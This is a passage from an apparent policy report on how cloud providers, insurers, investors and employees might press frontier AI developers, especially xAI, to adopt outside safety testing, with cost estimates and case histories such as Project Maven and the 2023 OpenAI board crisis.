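1. Write the standard before there is a dispute, and apply it to every frontier model, including the provider's own. For example, each model might need a published safety framework, an outside test for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a named person who can stop its release.
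2. Secure access to evidence. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon sells models, Amazon looks for abuse mainly with automated tools, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains. These can flag a suspicious user, but they are no substitute for testing a model before it goes on sale.
3. Give notice that names the missing practice and says what would satisfy the provider. Apple's first rejection left xAI to work out how far was far enough.
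4. Allow a realistic time for a remedy. Two business days is enough to delete a file but not to commission an outside test, which might need a month or two. The provider can keep the model in private preview until then.
5. Tighten restrictions in stages. The provider might stop taking new customers and impose filters before suspending the model altogether. Emergencies are different, and Google warns that it may suspend a project without notice if a violation creates an urgent security problem.
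6. Help existing customers move to another model, and tell the developer exactly what it must do to return.
7. Publish the decision, or at least the reason for it, so that other providers can judge whether to take the developer on.

Providers have commercial reasons to stop well short of this. Microsoft wants to offer models from every developer, as what Tom's Hardware calls an "AI supermarket". A strict rule would exclude some models, which Amazon or Oracle could then offer instead. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, and Amazon sells Anthropic's. If either removed Grok for failing a test, xAI would accuse it of protecting a partner, and the provider would need published test results to answer convincingly.

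The companies also depend on one another. Google could remove Grok from its app store, but it rents computers from Grok's owner, SpaceX. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX too, and is also a supplier. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reports that one of xAI's products will run partly on Anthropic's model. Google and Anthropic could each hurt SpaceX by withdrawing, but SpaceX could hurt them in return.

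A provider may also fear angering the government. Federal agencies use Grok, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how far officials would go against a company that insisted on its own limits. A cloud company that removed a model from its government service over a missing safety test might face similar anger, even if its contract allowed the removal.

These drawbacks are smallest before a model goes on sale, when no customer depends on it and the provider can say that its tests are unfinished. Microsoft acted at that stage with Grok 4 and obtained a delay, a filter and a frank warning to buyers. It could also have asked for an outside test of dangerous capabilities, and it will have another chance to ask with each new version of Grok.

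## Insurers

An insurer that covers an AI developer has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has its own reason to find out how careful the developer is. A cloud company, by contrast, earns money from a model's sales whether or not anyone has tested the model.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer has five main ways to influence a company:

1. It asks questions before agreeing to cover the company, such as who tests its models and who can stop a release.
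2. It sets a price. A riskier company pays a higher premium, and a deductible leaves the company to pay the first part of any loss.
3. It sets conditions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a company's staff to prove their identity in two ways when they log in.
4. It inspects. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers reactor operators, employs nuclear engineers who visit the plants, and their findings affect the premium.
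5. It refuses to cover the company, or rejects a claim because the company broke the policy's terms.

Insurance can also make a company more careless, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. An insurer makes the world safer only if its efforts reduce risk by more than this moral hazard increases it.

Insurance has a mixed record of reducing risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews studies in which insurance reduced rare and severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. It did little good against small, frequent pollution and sometimes did harm. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. The Three Mile Island accident happened even though a specialist insurer covered the plant's operator.

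### How frontier developers measure up

Cristian Trout, who wrote that article, works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if something is making companies less careful than they should be. Frontier AI developers may be less careful because they are racing for market share, competitors can copy safety research they didn't pay for, one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, and founders tend to be overconfident.

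The insurer must also be able to correct the problem and have a reason to do so. The table shows whether the main conditions for this hold for frontier developers.

| Condition | Why it helps | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few, large policyholders | Inspecting each one is worth the cost | Met |
| High limits that include catastrophes | Insurers pay far more attention to policies that could cost them over about $100 million | Mostly not met; ordinary policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure |
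| Clear, strict liability | Preventing harm saves the insurer more than legal manoeuvres do | Not met; there is almost no case law |
| A risk that insurers can model | They can tell which precautions are worth requiring | Not met; the technology changes too fast |
| A specialist insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders | It knows the industry and gains from preventing accidents | Not met for catastrophes |
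| Little competition among insurers | An insurer that pays for safety research keeps the benefit | Not met; several compete to cover smaller failures, and hardly anyone sells catastrophe cover |

The liability rule matters because it determines what the insurer has to pay for. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, so an insurer can save money by helping it look careful.

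Negligence law gives insurers one reason to ask about voluntary safety norms. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal weight, because American courts ask what reasonable care required. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat owner for not having a working radio aboard, although tugboats commonly went without one. A developer that refuses a test its peers accept would have a weaker defense than the tugboat owner, because it could not claim to have followed common practice. An insurer could reasonably charge that developer more, although nobody knows how courts will treat frontier AI.

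### The exclusions of 2026

For years, insurers covered many AI losses without meaning to, because their policies did not mention AI. The industry calls this "silent AI". Insurers can end this coverage by adding an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from a policy.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, had already written a broader exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes all four.

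| Exclusion | Type of policy | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
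| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Cover for directors and officers, professional errors, and managers of benefit plans | Claims over using or developing AI, including over the company's AI policies and procedures |

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) says the standard forms define generative AI broadly, to include any machine-learning model that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A frontier developer whose general liability policy contained CG 40 47 would still be covered if a visitor slipped in its lobby, but not if its model injured someone. Berkley's exclusion could matter even more to a developer, because it would probably remove cover for a claim that directors had ignored their own safety framework.

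It is harder to find out how often insurers use these clauses. Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the standard forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states. These are filings with regulators, so they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

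An insurer may also file an exclusion just to have the option of using it later. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. In July, a vice president at ISO's parent company, Verisk, who had helped write the standard forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market still split in September, when most insurers' policies did not mention AI.

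Exclusions for AI losses mostly weaken insurers' ability to restrain a holdout, because an insurer that will never pay for an AI accident has no reason to ask how a developer tests its models. Silent cover, where the policy doesn't mention AI, isn't much better, because an insurer that hasn't noticed a risk doesn't ask about it either. Only affirmative cover, where the policy expressly includes AI losses, gives the insurer both a reason and an opportunity to inspect the developer.

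Exclusions may be a step towards that kind of cover. Insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies about twenty years ago and then sold separate cyber policies, which now come with security conditions. Some insurers already cover only companies that disclose how they use and govern AI. Verisk's vice president argued that insurers might refuse to insure a company at all if they could not exclude a risk. But cyber insurers still exclude or tightly limit many catastrophes, and AI insurers may likewise cover chatbot errors but exclude biological weapons.

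### How large developers cover their own losses

A large developer may not need an insurer. Anthropic has disclosed the most about this, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). On a smaller scale, Anthropic's insurance has already failed to pay the full cost of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

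Anthropic can afford to cover much of its liability itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand. In December 2025, Trout thought that a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most that any company can insure, might bankrupt Anthropic. That liability would now take about 15% of the company's money. The money has other uses, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, but Anthropic would still buy insurance more for convenience than for survival.

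A large company can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The law firm Fenwick reports in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that companies are increasingly considering captives to fill the gaps that AI exclusions leave. A captive sets money aside for accidents, and if it buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers), the reinsurer may ask hard questions. But because the parent owns the captive, the captive is unlikely to insist on a test that the parent has refused.

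Less is known about how Meta and xAI insure themselves. Meta is rich enough to pay for most accidents itself, and xAI is backed by SpaceX.

### What a premium discount can achieve

An insurer could offer a discount to any company that pays for an outside test of dangerous capabilities. To cover the cost, the percentage discount would have to equal the yearly cost of testing divided by the yearly premium. The testing costs and policy limits in this example are invented. The premium rates come from Trout, who gives 3% of the limit as the top of the usual range for technology companies' professional cover, and 10% as the most that insurers might charge for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover.

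| | Small company | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of testing | $300,000 | $40 million |
| Most the policy would pay | $50 million | $300 million |
| Premium as a share of that limit | 3% | 10% |
| Yearly premium | $1.5 million | $30 million |
| Discount needed to cover the cost of testing | 20% | 133% |

A 20% discount is large, but an insurer might offer it if the test ruled out the risks that worried it most. The insurer can put more pressure on a small company by refusing to cover it without the test. Business customers rarely buy from a developer without liability insurance, so a refusal could cost the company far more than $300,000.

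The large developer would lose money on the test even if its insurance were free, and it can also go without insurance. Suppose it expects its accidents to cost $20 million a year and would pay another $5 million to avoid the uncertainty. It would then pay up to $25 million for the policy, and at $30 million it would rather cover its own losses. If the insurer lowered the price to $22 million, the policy would be worth $3 million more to the developer than it cost. The insurer could therefore impose conditions costing up to $3 million, far less than the $40 million test. In the earlier inequality, s is close to 1 because the developer's own money is a close substitute for insurance.

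### Asking business customers which model they use

Insurers might have more influence over a holdout through its customers. A bank or retailer that builds a product on Grok needs insurance for it, and the insurer could ask which model the product uses, who tested that model and what the results were.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends much of this. It proposes that insurers base a system's premium on its test scores and safeguards, because accident records go out of date too quickly. Insurers currently seem to ask too little. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous AI systems.

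Insurers could start with public evidence, such as Microsoft's warnings that some versions of Grok were less safe than other models it sold. They could also pay for tests together, so that each insurer wouldn't need to hire its own AI experts. They did this in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to address the new dangers of electricity. But insurers that jointly refused to cover one developer's customers would risk an antitrust case.

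A small surcharge would probably change little. Suppose a business pays $100,000 a year for insurance and $1 million for a model. If its insurer adds 20% because nobody outside the developer has tested the model, the business pays $20,000 more. The developer could offset that by cutting its price by 2%. It would be much harder for the developer to make up for an insurer refusing to cover any product built on the model.

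Insurers also have reasons not to single out a holdout. Three developers account for over 80% of the AI models that businesses use, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer worried about this might welcome customers who use a fourth developer, even one with weaker safety practices. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at model suppliers. This exclusion is sensible protection for insurers, but it removes much of their reason to compare suppliers.

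The larger problem is that customers' insurers care about different harms from those that safety frameworks address. A retailer's insurer wants to know whether a chatbot will invent a refund policy or leak customer data. If a stranger uses the same model to make a biological weapon, the victims are unlikely to sue the retailer. Pressure through customers could therefore make models more reliable while doing little about the dangers that the frameworks cover.

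### How America insures nuclear power

American nuclear power is the usual model for insuring rare disasters. In its early days nobody would insure a reactor, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act now pays for harm to the public in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | What the law does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | About $500 million per site | Requires operators to buy the cover |
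| Second | All reactor operators together | More than $13 billion | Requires each operator to contribute after an accident anywhere in the country |
| Above both | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount | Caps the industry's liability and commits Congress to consider further compensation |

If an accident caused $3 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million. The operators would share the other $2.5 billion, or about $26 million for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors. An accident that caused $50 billion of damage would far exceed the cap. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping what the industry pays does not limit the harm.

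The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. NEIL insures only members of INPO, the industry body whose inspectors gave Peach Bottom its worst grade, and it uses INPO's inspection results when it sets premiums. A careless operator therefore pays higher premiums every year, even without an accident.

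NEIL's link with INPO rests on contracts rather than on the Price-Anderson Act, so a group of AI developers could copy it without new legislation by forming a mutual insurer that admits only companies that pass an outside test. But the contracts work partly because the regulator can shut down a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. An AI developer that stayed out of a voluntary mutual could keep selling its models.

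Sharing losses did not by itself make the operators police each other. Congress added the second layer in 1975, but the operators founded INPO and NEIL only after Three Mile Island. Trout points to the timing of the payments, since operators pay into the second layer only after an accident but pay NEIL's premiums in advance. The fear caused by the accident probably mattered at least as much as the timing.

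### Compulsory cover and a developers' mutual

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a similar law for AI. It would apply only to the few frontier developers, and each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. The policies could not contain the usual exclusions, such as those for biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and could not be a captive, meaning one owned by the developer it insures.

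Insurers would probably not sell that much cover willingly, and Trout expects cover above about $500 million to be hard to get. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't form one, it would force insurers into a joint pool, which would charge more. Trout and colleagues also suggest a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, and government support for the largest losses.

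Under such a law, if the premium were 10% of the cover, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, and a 20% discount would pay for the $40 million test in the earlier example. On the earlier estimate, holding back a model for a month costs a large developer almost $120 million in sales, so the discount would have to be about 60% to offset the delay. The threat of refusal would matter more, because a developer without cover would be breaking the law. The insurer would in effect be granting licences, and a legislature should decide whether it wants a private body to have that power.

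Without a law, a mutual would probably not attract the companies that most need it, since overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance. It might still attract Meta, because members elect a mutual's board and Meta has been more willing to do safety work that it controls. But member control could also let developers agree on undemanding standards, particularly under negligence law, where a higher standard of care would expose them all to more lawsuits.

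The history of insurance partly supports critics who say that nobody can price a disaster that has never happened. Insurers had not foreseen an attack like that of 11 September 2001, and affordable terrorism cover became scarce afterwards. They have done better with dangers they knew about but could not measure well. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya cyberattack caused $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers as a whole paid out only about a third of their premiums that year. This shows that they charged enough overall, but not that they could tell a careful company from a careless one. An AI insurer that could not tell them apart could still charge developers by the scale of their operations and require basic precautions, but it could not offer a well-founded discount for safety.

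A harder problem is that an insurer's losses stop at the policy's limit, and a developer's stop at bankruptcy. If a precaution makes a $100 billion disaster one percentage point less likely, it is worth $1 billion to society, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion saves only $20 million in expected payouts. If the precaution costs $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to demand it. Insurance can still help when the same precautions prevent both moderate and extreme disasters, as testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge might. For disasters much larger than the policy's limit, a government that wants a precaution will have to require it directly.

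Money may also matter less to these companies than the calculations assume. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If that is right, they would hardly notice a premium of $200 million, and compulsory insurance would work mainly by letting insurers inspect companies and refuse to cover them.

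Those tools can turn into paperwork. Some cyber insurers provide their customers with lawyers who keep damaging information hidden, which lowers costs without making anyone safer. An AI insurer could accept a safety framework and a signed questionnaire, both of which xAI could produce without changing how it releases models. Strict liability would make this less tempting, because good paperwork would no longer be a defence. The insurer should also choose the tester, test the version of the model that customers will use, and have the right to suspend cover if the developer releases a model that failed the test.

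## Investors and employees

Investors pay for an AI developer's chips, and employees build its models. Both groups can object by speaking up, such as by voting or complaining, or by leaving, which means selling their shares or resigning. The economist Albert Hirschman compared these two responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He warned that the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave, and that those who stay then object less forcefully.

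### Founders who can't be outvoted

At Meta and SpaceX, each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. A founder who keeps enough Class B shares can own less than half the company and still win every vote. Musk, for example, owned 42% of SpaceX's equity shortly before it went public, according to Fortune (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60.8% of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes can win at most 39.2%, even if every other shareholder supports it. He holds 3.42 billion votes, according to *Meta AGM Results* in corpgov, a corporate governance newsletter. The total is about 5.62 billion, calculated from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which states that shareholders with 5.18 billion votes, or 92.19% of the total, took part in the annual meeting on 27 May 2026.

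SpaceX listed its shares on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), projected that Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering. His share has probably risen since, because Class B shares generally convert to Class A shares and lose their extra votes when other holders sell them. If Musk has kept the shares he held at the listing, the October share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) would give him about 86% of the votes, so a proposal he opposed could win at most about 14%.

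SpaceX also makes it very hard for shareholders to put a proposal to a vote. A shareholder or group must have held at least 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, for six months. They must also solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes, which means asking Musk, because all other shareholders together hold less than 18%.

The National Law Review points out that the extra votes have no end date. SpaceX also planned to use Nasdaq's exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder, one of which waives the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The September accord asks each company for an independent board committee on safety, but at SpaceX, Musk can decide who sits on the board from which that committee is drawn.

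Founder control can help safety, because a founder can spend money on precautions even when other shareholders would rather keep it as profit, and outsiders have only one person to persuade. Zuckerberg took the September accord from an idea to a signed document in about a week. But other shareholders can't overrule a founder who refuses a norm.

### The 2026 votes at Meta

Two proposals at Meta's May meeting concerned AI, and a third concerned the extra votes. corpgov estimated how outside shareholders voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from the total against each proposal.

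| Proposal | Support among all votes | Support among outside holders |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Dual-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Shareholders cast 504 million votes for the first proposal and 4,447 million against. Excluding Zuckerberg's 3,419 million votes leaves about 1,028 million against, so 32.9% of the 1,532 million outside votes were in favour. This assumes that he voted all his shares against the proposal, which is very likely, though Meta does not disclose how he voted.

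Most outside shareholders supported the proposal on share structure, but Zuckerberg's votes blocked it. The two AI proposals would have failed even without his votes. Both concerned data, so the results are weak evidence of how investors would vote on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who wants a vote on such testing at the 2027 meeting would ordinarily have to submit a proposal by about the middle of this December.

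Even a shareholder proposal that wins a majority is usually only advice to the board. Companies can now more easily keep proposals off the ballot because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has stopped reviewing most requests to exclude them. In 2026, none of the seven proposals that Amazon sought to exclude went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. The year before, four proposals reached the ballot despite Amazon's attempts to exclude them.

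Shareholder votes can have more effect at a company without a controlling founder. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board by persuading the largest asset managers to back its candidates. Microsoft and Amazon also have no controlling shareholder, and both sell Grok. An investor who can't outvote Musk could ask those two companies what tests they require before they sell a model.

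### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX acknowledged that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode increased the risk of exploitative images, lawsuits and a backlash from advertisers. It disclosed investigations in several countries, as well as proposed class actions over sexualised images, and said it had already lost access to some markets. It also warned that removal from Apple's or Google's app store could materially limit its ability to distribute its apps.

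In the same passage, SpaceX listed new AI laws as a risk because they might force it to restrict its less constrained modes. Investors who read both warnings could reasonably conclude that Grok needs stronger safeguards, or that SpaceX should lobby against the laws.

Disclosure also protects the company, because a shareholder who loses money over Grok's images will struggle to claim that SpaceX hid the danger. By August, SpaceX had set aside $354 million for probable losses from lawsuits, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The lawsuits it described included disputes over privacy and patents as well as Grok's deepfakes. SpaceX's capital spending in the second quarter was $18.4 billion, a rate at which it would spend the whole $354 million in less than two days.

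### Why selling shares does so little

An investor who sells shares takes no money out of the company, because the buyer pays the seller. The sale hurts the company only if it lowers the share price for long enough that the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. Economists call this a rise in the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that investors require.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), by the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, estimates how much ethical investors raise a company's cost of capital by refusing to hold its shares. When some investors refuse, others must hold more of the shares than they would like, and the price falls until the expected return makes up for the added risk. The fall is small if the boycotters own a small part of the market, if the targeted companies make up a small part of it, or if their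 shares move much like other shares. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that existing ethical investing changes the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To raise it by more than one percentage point, ethical investors would need over 80% of all investable wealth.

A simplified version of the calculation is

extra return = a × w × b/(1 − b) × v

where a measures how much investors dislike risk, w is the company's share of the market, b is the share of investors' money that joins the boycott, and v is the part of the variance in the company's returns that other shares can't reproduce. Suppose a is 2, w is 2% and v is 0.12. If 2% of investors' money joins the boycott, the extra return is about 0.01 percentage points. On $75 billion of new shares, roughly what SpaceX planned to sell in June, that comes to $7 million a year. The boycott would need about 10% of all the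 money in the market to cost the company $40 million a year, the price of the outside test in the earlier examples.

Some research suggests that investors have a larger effect when they avoid a company's shares. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares, which many institutions avoid, returned around 3% a year more than comparable shares. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later attributed the gap to other features of those companies, such as high profits. Even if avoidance did cause the gap, institutions had avoided those industries for decades, and an AI developer can train several generations of models in that time.

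SpaceX has already been through a much larger fall in its share price than a boycott is likely to cause. By early August its shares were about 50% below their peak, and its capital spending was a major question for investors, according to Fortune (2026). Its AI revenue still nearly tripled in the third quarter, to $7.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

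Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to keep their shares and use their votes. This is good advice at ExxonMobil, but the founders' votes make it nearly useless at Meta and SpaceX. An investor there may still prefer to sell to avoid profiting from conduct they think is wrong, but the sale is unlikely to change that conduct.

### When investors have power

Investors have the most power before they invest. A young company that needs cash may accept conditions, board seats or vetoes to get it. Investors can also apply pressure later if they hold enough votes. In June 2017, five large investors in Uber demanded that its founder, Travis Kalanick, resign as chief executive after a series of scandals, including complaints of sexual harassment at the company. They controlled about 40% of the votes, and he resigned within a day.

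Investors can also use this power to loosen a restraint. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Critics saw it as weakening the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. SoftBank could have used the same kind of condition to require an outside safety test.

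For xAI, that opportunity has largely passed. State controllers and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, objected to SpaceX's voting rules before the company published its prospectus. The prospectus included every rule they had criticised, and the offering went ahead. SpaceX had $51 billion in cash by the end of September, so it can go a long time before it needs more from reluctant investors.

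Lenders can also use covenants, which are promises in a loan contract that let the lender demand repayment if the borrower breaks them. SpaceX owed about $29 billion in long-term debt in March, including a $20 billion bridge loan, and covenants in its credit agreements restrict its dividends. A lender could require an outside test of each new model, or offer a lower interest rate in return for one. On $20 billion, a discount of 0.2 percentage points would save the borrower $40 million a year, enough to pay for the test. But existing loans that reward environmental progress usually adjust the rate by much less. Lenders also care mainly about repayment, and a borrower with SpaceX's cash can refuse the condition and pay off the loan.

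Shareholders can sue if a company misleads them. Suppose a developer falsely tells investors that outsiders test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons. If the truth comes out and the share price falls, shareholders can try to recover their losses. This gives some legal force to a voluntary promise, provided it is specific. Courts often dismiss claims over vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", so the risk of being sued gives companies a reason to promise little.

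At SpaceX this is harder, because its bylaws forbid shareholders to sue as a group. If a million shareholders each lost $5,000, a class action could seek $5 billion, but few lawyers would take a case worth $5,000. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes SpaceX as the first major company to go public with mandatory arbitration since the SEC allowed it in September 2025. The bylaws first send disputes to a Texas business court. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* reports that they are designed to then move the most important securities fraud claims into arbitration. SpaceX acknowledges that courts may not enforce all of these provisions.

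Meta's shareholders have had more success in court. On the second day of a trial in July 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders settled a shareholder lawsuit over the company's privacy failures. But the shareholders had accused them of letting Meta violate a binding order from the Federal Trade Commission, and directors who ignore a voluntary norm violate no such order.

### The departures from xAI

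Employees may have more influence than shareholders over a company with a controlling founder, because the founder can outvote shareholders but needs employees to build models. According to *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026), at least 11 engineers and two cofounders announced in the week of 9 February 2026 that they were leaving xAI. The cofounders were Tony Wu, who led the work on reasoning, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety. By then, six of the twelve founders had left, five of them within a year.

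Other people responsible for safety left that winter, including Norman Mu, who led the team that produced xAI's first risk management framework and first model cards. Those documents, which critics had obtained in 2025, remained after he left.

The reasons people left are less clear, and *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) found no exact ones. Ba thanked Musk publicly and promised to stay close as a friend. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation in which xAI had to part with people. The Information had reported a week earlier that Musk was unhappy with progress on Grok. Several of those who left used money from the merger with SpaceX to start companies.

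The complaints about safety came from two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge (Field, 2026, *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). At least one had left before the February departures, so their reasons may not apply to the people who left that week. They also complained that xAI was only catching up with its rivals. One explained why staff seldom objected: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants" (Tangermann, *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*). Safety was probably one of several reasons people left.

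### The engineer who sued

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's listing, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court. He says that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. His claims include retaliation and wrongful discharge (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). The companies did not immediately comment, and by early December no ruling had been reported.

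Kim says Musk expected xAI to test its models properly and that Ba ignored this, whereas the anonymous employees in The Verge blamed Musk. If Kim is right, the departure of xAI's head of safety may have removed an obstacle to safety work. Kim has money at stake in blaming his former supervisor, but he had no obvious reason to be kind to Musk while suing Musk's companies. A trial could help settle which account is right, since lawyers on both sides can demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath.

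### Did the departures change anything?

No public evidence shows that xAI changed a policy to keep staff or win them back. The people who left in February made no joint demand that Musk could have granted. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

xAI also has a source of replacements that most start-ups lack. In June it put a SpaceX engineer from the Starlink satellite business in charge of the team of specialists who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). He replaced another xAI employee, and there is no sign that the change had anything to do with safety. But it shows that Musk can fill a post from his other companies, where people already know how he works.

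This fits Hirschman's warning. If the employees who most wanted outside tests have left, the next manager who proposes skipping one will meet less opposition. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because employees who stay quiet may be content, afraid or indifferent. But later versions of Grok seem to have had more training in refusing harmful requests, so someone at xAI was still doing safety work.

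### Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon project begun in 2017 that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

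Google's Project Maven contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, while the company's revenue in 2017 was about $111 billion. The employees were therefore asking Google to give up little immediate revenue, though Google staff had hoped the contract would lead to far more military work. Project Maven continued without Google, and Palantir became one of its main contractors.

Google kept the pledge for less than seven years. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. It signed its Pentagon contract that July. By then Google had made large layoffs, and its rivals were doing military work too. A policy that employees win through protest may last only as long as the company fears another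 protest.

OpenAI's employees won faster. On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees had soon signed, and Microsoft said it would hire all of them. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a new board.

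| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 | xAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved | About 4,000 of roughly 85,000 signed; about a dozen resigned | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to resign | At least 13 left in one week |
| Joint demand | End the work on Project Maven | Restore Altman and replace the board | None |
| Alternative employer | Many, but no joint offer | Microsoft, for everyone | Rivals and start-ups, one person at a time |
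| Time from letter to result | About two months | Two days | No letter |
| Result | Contract not renewed; pledge dropped in 2025 | Altman returned | No known change in policy |

OpenAI's staff could threaten the whole company because nearly all of them signed the letter saying they might quit, and the board had no time to replace them. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. At Google, a much smaller share of the workforce backed the employees' demands, but that was enough to win a concession that required little of the company.

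Resignations put more pressure on a developer when they happen together. Suppose 50 researchers resign at once and delay a large developer's next model by a month. On the earlier estimate, the delay would cost the developer almost $120 million in sales, three times the cost of the outside test. If the same 50 leave one by one over two years, the developer can replace each of them in time to avoid a delay and may pay little more than recruiters' fees. Threatening to resign also works better than resigning, because the company can still persuade the researchers to stay.

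The OpenAI case is an awkward model for people who want safer AI because it showed that employees can defeat a body set up to restrain their company. The staff overruled the board's dismissal of Sam Altman, even though the board's legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission and not to investors. A law firm's later review found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the staff were not simply opposing caution.

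### Pay

OpenAI's employees had a financial interest in getting what they demanded. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Safety demands usually conflict with employees' financial interests. An engineer who persuades a developer to delay a release, for example, may reduce the value of their own shares.

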